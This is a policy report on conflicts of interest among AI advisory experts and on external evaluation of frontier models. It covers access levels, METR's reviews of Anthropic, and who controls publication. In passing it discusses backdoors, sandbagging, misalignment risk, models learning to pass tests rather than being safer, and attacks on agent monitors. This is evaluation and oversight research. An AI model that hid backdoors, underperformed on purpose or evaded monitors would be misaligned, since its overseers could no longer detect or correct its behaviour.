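Much of the dispute depends on whether experts with industry ties in fact give different advice from experts without them. Medical researchers have studied this since the mid-1990s. They have better data than AI researchers because most reports of drug trials name the funder, and some drug regulators ask committees of outside experts to vote on particular products.

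### Company money and drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by other sources. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. Only four papers compared how often studies reported harms, too few to establish whether company-sponsored studies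 differed.

The company studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, and more of them reported adequate blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which drug. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Someone who only checked the methods against a standard list would have missed this bias, just as a statistician could miss a badly set up AI test.

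An important weakness of the review is that companies may simply sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one out of three with other funders.

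Across all the drugs in the study, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker or marketer sponsored the trial. Most of this gap arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other rules and habits changed in the same period. Oostrom also found that companies tested more effective drugs and chose weaker ones for comparison, so Lundh's figures partly reflect differences in which drugs the trials compared.

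Providers that published only their reassuring tests could also mislead the EU's scientific panel, even if none of its members had industry ties.

### Votes on drug advisory committees

The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs are the closest medical equivalent to the panel. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011 with the financial interests those members had reported.

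Members with an interest only in the company behind the drug had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times as high as members with no ties. This would raise a 60% chance of a favourable vote to about 69%. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise the same 60% chance to about 88%. For members with interests in both the company and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

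Two earlier studies, including one that the FDA commissioned in 2009, found no significant link between industry ties and votes. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), a Milbank Quarterly press release about the new study, attributes the different result to a much larger set of votes. It adds that owning part of the company, or giving paid talks only for that company, was also associated with favourable votes.

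Pham-Kanter did not assign ties to members at random, so the study cannot show how the same people would have voted without them. She also examined several kinds of tie, which makes it more likely that the most striking figure is partly due to chance. A vote for a company's drug is not necessarily a mistake, since some drugs deserve approval.

Other researchers have found weaker effects or none. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found little significant evidence that FDA committee members voted in their financial interests. Cochrane's review *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020) pooled four studies covering 629 advisory committee reports and found favourable recommendations 20% more often where there were financial conflicts, with a margin of error from slightly less often to 45% more often. The reviewers also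 warned that 15 of their 21 studies compared documents that might have differed in other ways, such as the drug they covered.

The evidence is clearer for people who speak at advisory committee meetings than for the members who vote. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and described the evidence on members' votes as mixed, but public speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Hearing company staff as witnesses instead of seating them on a panel keeps them from voting, but members should still expect their evidence to favour the company.

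### Ties to one company and ties to several

In an interview with Relias Media, Pham-Kanter offered two explanations for why experts with more financial ties showed less bias. They may depend less on any one company. They may also differ from the start, perhaps being more expert or more sceptical than those who work with only one company.

Another, simpler possibility is that a consultant to both a drug's maker and its main rival gains from one relationship what they lose from the other, so they wouldn't clearly profit from voting either way.

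How this applies to AI depends on the reason for it. If opposing interests cancel out, a researcher with grants from both OpenAI and Google might be fairly neutral about a qualified alert against one of them, but not about recommending expensive tests for every provider, where the companies' interests are not opposed. If the explanation is that companies compete to hire the best and most independent experts, a regulator can learn something about an expert from the number of ties, but the ties do not protect against bias.

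Counting ties could also create a bad incentive. Pham-Kanter warned that an expert with one tie might seek out others to look like an unbiased expert in high demand. The FDA evidence therefore supports examining an exclusive tie more closely, though it is a poor reason to reward experts for adding ties. It is also uncertain whether several ties are safer than one, because the odds ratios of 1.16 and 1.49 are not far apart.

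### Industry money in AI research

The best-known study of AI academics, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), is now mainly of historical interest. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for funding from large technology companies.

Of the 149 professors with known funding sources, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of these companies at some point. The share rises to 84% when past jobs, internships and funding for graduate study are included. By this broader measure, 32 of the 33 professors with at least one paper on AI ethics had ties to the companies.

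These figures are easy to misread. The 77 professors with direct funding were 29% of the whole group, which included more than 100 whose funding the researchers could not establish. A single fellowship during a doctorate counted as a tie, even if it was decades old. The four universities attract more company money than most. Most importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions. Drawing on the history of tobacco companies, they argued that money influences research without anyone intending it to, but acknowledged that they could not prove intent and that the comparison with tobacco was imperfect.

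ICCL cited this study in its letter to the Commission to support its claim that companies had captured academia. The study is evidence that ties were common, but not that the professors' advice was unreliable.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten major AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

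*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports a higher figure for research on language technology, with conflicts of interest in about one in three papers. Gnewuch and Ruas counted only funding that a paper acknowledged, so they missed many ties through authors' employers. Their data also leave out NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences. Neither study measured whether papers with ties were more favorable to companies.

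In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Nature*, *Science* and related journals. They found that 49% of the papers involved recent funding, employment or collaboration ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 13% declared a competing interest. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules would cover.

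Some of the editors and reviewers who judged the papers also had industry ties. About a third of the papers with academic editors went to an editor with recent industry ties. About 30% of the 82 reviewers whom the journals named had ties recent enough to declare.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the worry that company money shifts researchers' attention from product design to users' behaviour. But companies may have funded misinformation research because the public was demanding it, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to have shown that money caused the pattern.

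*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, gives an example of how a choice of method can favour a company. Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, while collaborations between Meta and academics used a stricter one to study possible harms to the 2020 US election. One of these collaborations found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but treated the result as not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The result would have counted as an effect under the threshold used for benefits. This kind of bias is hard to spot because the correction is normal good practice. An AI panel has to make similar choices when it decides how much evidence of danger is enough.

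*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an AI policy article that called for more evidence before governments adopt far-reaching regulation. Five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had company affiliations that it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed these, but 12 other people made the same argument, so the affiliations do not show that anyone changed their mind for money.

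### The EU's expert group of 2018

The European Commission took advice on AI from a High-Level Expert Group of 52 members, which published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019. According to Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, half of the members came from industry, with 23 from companies such as Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM and three from lobby associations. The group also included four experts in ethics and ten organisations that worked on consumer protection and civil rights.

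Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, the two proposed red lines against autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

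Metzinger said that industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refers instead to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh up. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, gave a similar account. She said industry members had played down the risks, and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, as a leading opponent of the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, so their story comes mainly from the side that lost the dispute over the red lines.

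Industry ties do less to explain why the group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people. The strongest opposition came from two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Floridi had been willing to join an ethics board at Google, but many members simply thought these risks were unrealistic. The group reduced the section to a footnote. Seven years later, loss of control was among the scientific panel's first projects.

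Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat on the EU's AI ethics group, received some funding from technology companies but still pushed for red lines, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The Commission refused to release members' declarations of independence, so outsiders could not check which other members had industry ties.

In an opinion piece excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document of its kind in the world. The red lines were dropped, but the AI Act later banned social scoring and restricted police use of facial recognition.

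The case is good evidence that company representatives can weaken a document when they hold half the seats, but it is weaker evidence about the scientific panel, which has no current company employees.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

Suppose experts with ties to a company do give it more favourable advice. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Money changes views.** An expert becomes more sympathetic after accepting a grant or a board seat.
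- **Companies pick people who already agree.** The expert's views stay the same, but the company funds the expert because of them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection".
- **Insiders know more.** The expert has seen the product up close and has good reasons to think well of it.

The right response depends on why industry-affiliated experts give different advice. If money changes their views, they could become more impartial once they sold their shares or gave up their contracts. If companies pick experts who already agree with them, those experts would give the same advice after cutting their ties. A regulator would then need to look at the experts' past positions and appoint people who disagree with those positions. If industry experts know more, excluding them would make the advice worse.

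Most studies cannot separate the three explanations. Lundh's review cannot because the trials it covered differed in too many ways. Oostrom's comparison of identical drugs rules out the explanation that sponsors had better products, but the main cause it found was selective publication, which can happen without any scientist changing their mind.

Pham-Kanter's results give some reason to doubt that superior knowledge is the whole explanation. Experts who work with several companies probably know at least as much as those who work with one, yet they were not clearly more favourable. But the study cannot separate the effect of money from that of selection. A company may well invite doctors who already like its drug onto its advisory board, which could explain much of the very high figure for board members.

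Cooper and Golec studied FDA committees after an Act of Congress effectively removed members with financial conflicts. The average expertise of members fell sharply, and votes for approval went up. If financial ties had been the main cause of favourable votes, votes for approval should have gone down. The result suggests that many of the excluded experts had been demanding judges, though the drugs before the committees may also have changed.

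The best test would follow the same experts before and after they gained a tie, or give some of them a tie at random. Experiments that change how auditors are paid come close to this. *Experts and Financial Ties (2016)* proposes a statistical alternative for FDA committees, estimating each member's skill and bias separately. The studies of AI and social media research used none of these methods. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all years of company support. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies continuing to work with the most productive researchers.

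### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

The FDA figures give a rough idea of how much ties could matter on the scientific panel. The earlier example assumed that all 15 of the 60 members with ties would vote against an alert, while 60% of the other 45 would support it. The table instead assumes that ties raise the odds of opposing the alert by as much as they raised the odds of a favourable vote at the FDA.

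| Effect of a tie to the provider | Chance that a tied member supports the alert | Expected votes (31 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36 |
| Same as an exclusive tie at the FDA (1.49) | 50% | 34.5 |
| Same as an exclusive advisory board seat (4.97) | 23% | 30.5 |
| All tied members oppose it | 0% | 27 |

With an average exclusive tie, the alert would usually still pass, but with advisory board seats its chances would be about even. Both figures probably overstate the danger in a vote, because 15 members are unlikely to have exclusive ties to the same provider. However, the figures leave out any influence that tied members have on their colleagues, which would increase the danger.

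Bias could be worse in AI than in medicine. A drug trial has a standard measure of success, which researchers usually have to register in advance. AI tests change constantly, and testers have more freedom to choose a set-up that favors a particular conclusion. Companies also control more of the evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the situation with technology companies to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. An AI researcher who offends a company may lose access to its models as well as a grant.

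Share ownership may be a bigger problem too. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on the most advanced models own equity in the companies that make them, and ownership was among the ties that Pham-Kanter linked to favourable votes. Exclusive ties also seem common. In the social media study, 21% of authors had a tie to at least one of the four companies and 7% had ties to more than one, so about two-thirds of the tied authors had ties to just one of the four.

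Favourable advice is harder to identify for AI than for drugs. An FDA committee member who favours a company votes for its drug. A finding that an AI model is extremely good at hacking could lead to stricter duties for the provider, but it could also impress investors and customers. An expert with shares in the provider might therefore exaggerate the model's abilities instead of playing them down, and researchers who looked only for reassuring advice would miss this.

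The medical evidence is strong enough to justify keeping people who own shares in a provider or sit on its advisory board out of decisions about that provider. It does not justify excluding people for an old internship or a small university grant, since nobody has shown that such ties change advice about AI. Researchers could start to test this if the Commission published members' votes alongside their declarations of interests, but even if every member voted, it would take about 262 alerts to produce as many votes as Pham-Kanter had.

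## Can outsiders test models well enough to advise on them?

If a regulator keeps people with strong financial ties out of decisions about particular companies, it has to rely more on academics and think tank staff. They can help only if they can find out what a model does without working for the company that built it. Their success depends on their skill, what the company shows them, and how much time and computing power they have.

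### What an outside evaluator needs

Suppose a university team wants to check a provider's claim that its new model cannot break into a hospital's computer network. The team first needs a test set, which is a collection of tasks with a way to score each attempt. Many test sets are public, including Cybench, but the model's training data may have included their tasks, so the team would also write some tasks of its own and keep them secret.

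Outside testers also need software that lets the model act as an agent, keeps it away from real computers and records each step. Good free tools are available. The AI Security Institute released Inspect, which runs both simple question sets and long agent tasks. The non-profit EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness for standard benchmarks. Anthropic released Petri, in which one AI model holds long test conversations with another and a third scores them. Transluce's Docent helps testers search the logs. With these tools, a small team can build tests much like a company's.

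Other needs are harder to meet. The team has to pay for every attempt the model makes. It needs documents on how the provider trained the model and ran its own tests. It also needs legal protection, because companies' terms of service often forbid trying to bypass safeguards, and a company could close the team's account or sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, rules that protect good-faith testers as long as they follow established practice.

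Above all, the team needs access to the model. Anyone can download a model with public weights and examine it however they like, so such models are useful for developing methods. But results from them do not show what a closed model can do.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The levels are meant to give a practical meaning to "appropriate" access, which the EU's Code of Practice calls for without specifying what it involves.

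**Access Level 1** is black-box access, in which testers send prompts and read the replies, but it gives them more than an ordinary customer gets. They can switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, use a version of the model that the provider has not trained to refuse, and read the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The provider also gives them the model's standing instructions, an outline of its training topics and a description of its safeguards.

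In the hospital example, the team could tell whether the model fails because it lacks the skill or because it refuses to help. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to reveal only obvious weaknesses. Testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones they choose. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. If the model behaved normally until it read a certain phrase, the team would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

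**Access Level 2** adds grey-box access, which lets a team train the model further on the team's own data, change how the model picks its words and see the probability of each word. The team also sees how the safety filters respond to each request and gets a detailed description of the provider's own tests. For example, the team could train the model on a few hundred solved hacking tasks and test it again. A large jump in its score would suggest that the model already had much of the ability but ordinary prompts hadn't brought it out, although the training might also have taught it something new.

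**Access Level 3** is white-box access to the model's internal calculations. Testers can look for internal patterns that accompany lying, or alter the calculations to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. They also get full reports and transcripts of the provider's tests, so they can check whether a low score came from a broken tool. Charnock and colleagues think this level probably gives the most accurate results, but they based that view on work with public-weight models because, as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

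| Access level | What testers can do | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts with safeguards switched off and read the model's reasoning | Obvious weaknesses, and abilities hidden by refusals | Backdoors, and abilities that need more than good prompts |
| 2 | Also retrain the model and see word probabilities | Abilities that prompts alone do not bring out, and gaps in filters | Signs that appear only in the internal calculations |
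| 3 | Also read and alter the internal calculations and see full test records | Some hidden behaviours and deliberate underperformance | Risks from other models or from the company's wider conduct |

More of one kind of access does not fully make up for a lack of another. Testers who have complete documents but cannot look inside the model will miss a backdoor that is detectable only there, and a team with one week has little time to read the documents. Even at the third level, a thorough search that finds no problems does not prove that there are none.

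### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers that sign the Code of Practice are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk, in addition to doing their own testing. A provider can go without independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider searched early and found nobody suitable.

Charnock and colleagues list several requirements on how providers should treat evaluators:

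- Most evaluations should last at least 20 business days.
- Evaluators should receive the model's specification, standing instructions, training data, test sets and past results where the risk and the method call for them.
- They should test whether safeguards still work when someone attacks them.
- For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the chains of thought.

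Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who do this later monitoring, provided the evaluators act responsibly. A company can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. These terms give the university team some of the legal protection it needs, but only against companies that have signed.

Charnock and colleagues match their first access level to what the Code calls "best practice", the second to "the state of the art" and the third to "more innovative" methods. They treat the first as the minimum for signatories and think companies could offer the second today. They admit that the Code is open to interpretation, and they could compare their reading only with the access that companies had made public.

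External evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, less than the Code's 20 days, though both models came out before the AI Office could enforce the rules. A longer test also has a disadvantage, because the provider may keep changing the model during those 20 days and may release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

### Why time and money matter

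Suppose that once in every 10,000 runs, an agent deletes files that its user told it to keep. If the runs are independent, the chance that testers see the fault at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. For 1,000 runs this is about 10%, so about nine in ten careful teams would miss the fault. Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The table adds invented but plausible conditions. Each run takes an hour and costs $5, and the provider allows 50 runs at a time.

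| Runs | Chance of seeing the fault | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 20 hours | $5,000 |
| 8,400 | 57% | 7 days | $42,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | Just over 8 days | $50,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 25 days | $150,000 |

With a week's access, the team would have little better than an even chance of finding the fault. Twenty business days, or about four weeks, would be just enough for 30,000 runs if the tests ran day and night without interruption. The cost is small for a large AI company, but testing for one fault in one model could use up a university group's yearly budget. The fault matters even though it is rare, because if customers ran the agent a million times a day, it would delete someone's files about 100 times a day.

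The same arithmetic helps a panel member interpret a provider's report of no faults in 1,000 runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true fault rate could still be as high as about one in 330.

Better access can reduce the number of test runs needed. A team that can see the model's word probabilities can calculate how likely it is to give a particular dangerous answer, without waiting for that answer to appear. This works for short answers that testers can specify in advance, but less well for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Extra runs are almost useless for finding a backdoor unless one of them happens to contain the trigger.

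### How much confidence an audit can give

Like METR, panel member Miles Brundage and colleagues favour assessing whole companies instead of single models. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes audits that cover how companies use unreleased models, protect their data and make decisions about safety. It ranks the audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence readers can place in the findings.

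At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

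A dishonest company could show evaluators a weaker model or leave out a damaging test, and current audits could not rule this out, which limits what any outsider can tell a regulator today. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions their findings depend on, and want the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A company can change a model or its surrounding software within days, so an audit from the spring may be a poor basis for a panel opinion in the autumn.

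The access levels and the assurance levels measure different things. A team could have full white-box access to one model and still not know that the company's staff were already using a more powerful one.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's repeated work with Anthropic's confidential material is the best recent evidence of what deep access can add. In an exercise published in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this argument. METR expected Anthropic to revise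 the public version.

Its October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

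Even with this limited access, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An academic who read only the public report would probably have overrated the monitoring.

The November assessment went much deeper. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's fuller list of what it reviewed, which includes forecasts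 for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

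Confidential data on unreleased models made a difference here because they make it hard to argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could make that argument. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place models that the company never released on the same timeline as the others.

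METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

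Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, which is very important for predicting what happens next. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. A second team might have interpreted it differently, but none has been able to examine it.

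Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models in this assessment. The assessment would score very low on Charnock and colleagues' scale because it involved no model access. Yet METR answered a question that no test of a single model could have settled. The right kind of access depends on the question, and a regulator that considered only model access would have missed this.

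Anthropic has since offered METR broader access on different terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Sizov's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026) describes the terms for the six people involved.

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
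|---|---|---|
| October review | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| November assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Team of six, announced in October | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |

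The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are better terms for the public, although the company still decides how to apply the categories.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about working as an evaluator, but her point about repeatability is sound. METR's November findings are based on eleven weeks inside one company, and only another team with the same access could repeat the work.

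### Government testers

Many government bodies, like academics, rely on companies' goodwill for access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given both bodies several versions of their safeguards, with details of the design and known weaknesses. This is close to the second access level and more than most academics get.

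Being a government body did not get the AI Security Institute enough time, however. It had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Apollo Research, a private evaluator. A company that wants to release a model quickly can give government and private testers equally little time.

The EU's AI Office has stronger formal powers than the British institute, since it can order employee-level access for the evaluators it appoints. But it may not be able to use those powers on a model that a company is still testing. The British institute works by agreement with companies and may see such a model before release. The AI Office has the advantage once a model is on the market and a company refuses to cooperate. It still needs people who know how to use that access, and the British institute has more experience with that kind of testing.

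### Leaks and trade secrets

Companies have reasons to limit access besides avoiding criticism. A tester who can see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A dishonest tester could use a model without safeguards to prepare a cyberattack. A leaked list of weaknesses in a company's filters would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may be preparing a release.

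Several technical measures reduce these risks. The provider can keep the model's weights on its own servers and let testers run deeper experiments through a controlled connection. It can also give testers temporary accounts that open only the files they need, and log everything they do. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that hide data from the people working with it, could allow still deeper access, but they are not yet efficient enough for routine use on very large models and require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

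The most sensitive material can stay in a reading room at the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing it to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. Auditors would need to check such a summary carefully, since a misleading one could hide the problem they were looking for.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards can probably handle the risks of the second access level. Their argument is persuasive for word probabilities and supervised retraining, which OpenAI has offered outsiders before. It is less certain for white-box access, because a thief could gain much more and outsiders have little experience with closed models.

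Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets, but they can also harm the public by stopping an evaluator from explaining a warning. The EU panel's ban on contracts with providers could exclude the people who have seen the most.

### What panel members can judge without access

Most members of the scientific panel will never examine the internals of a provider's model, but they can still judge whether the provider's evidence supports its conclusion. A safety report is weak evidence if it leaves out the model version, the number of runs or the effort put into elicitation, and members can recognize this without confidential information.

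Outsiders can also advise on general rules, such as how many runs a provider should complete before it describes a fault as rare. For this they need to know testing methods well, and they can learn a lot from public-weight models. Once a provider releases a closed model, they can test it through the public interface, but by then customers already have access to any dangerous abilities. The model's safeguards may also hide some abilities, and limits on use may prevent outsiders from collecting enough runs.

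Without access, members cannot tell whether a provider left out its worst results or is using a stronger model internally. They also cannot tell whether redacted evidence supports the conclusion an evaluator drew from it.

For some risks, even access to the models would not be enough. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. When a model does well on tests of its behaviour, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or only better at the tests. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that others cannot examine.

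The panel could make some progress on this without testing anything. METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A rapporteur could use that table to request specific items through the AI Office, which would be much easier to justify than a general demand for Anthropic's files.

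## How independent are evaluators, academics and think tanks?

The companies that give outside evaluators deep access also set most of the terms. An evaluator may take a company's money, need its permission to publish, hope for access to its next model or rely on a donor with a stake in the company. Evaluators often disclose such links, but it is much harder to find out whether these change what they report.

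### Payment and free access

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all of its outside testers, in money or in credits for using its models, and that no payment depends on the results. Some testers decline payment, but OpenAI does not name them.

METR's policy is not to accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and credits. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks some companies to cover its costs and does other assessments without charge. It discloses in its public reports whether it received funding, and it refuses any money that depends on the results.

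OpenAI calls all this work third-party assessment, but its contract refers to the tester as the "Supplier". By the usual definitions, a tester who accepts the fee is a second-party evaluator.

A fee that does not depend on the results can still create pressure if the tester wants another contract. Suppose a small testing company earns $200,000 from each of a provider's four releases a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work by 10 percentage points. Even if the provider pays in full for that report, the tester loses an expected $80,000 over the next year. A tester with twenty clients could absorb that loss more easily.

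Free credits can create the same dependence. Without them, a university group would need $150,000 for the 30,000 test runs in the earlier example.

### Company review before publication

OpenAI's outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts. Its examples of reports published after review are METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on the earlier model o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. METR said in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required the right to approve it.

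OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which give it more power than those two purposes require. Testers must submit their work for "review and approval in writing", and the excerpts do not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. The contract terms are also confidential, so a tester could not publish them without permission.

The definition of confidential information covers an unreleased model's output and any work a tester bases on it. It applies to particular versions of a model, and OpenAI might never release an early version without safeguards, so a tester's results on that version could stay confidential after the finished model was on sale. One excerpt lifts most restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets. It also lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the public version without approval, so a tester could repeat an experiment after release and report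 the results. The excerpts are only illustrations, so other testers may have better or worse terms.

SecureBio's principles give developers much less control over publication.

| Issue | OpenAI's published contract terms | SecureBio's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report | OpenAI must approve it | The developer sees it in advance |
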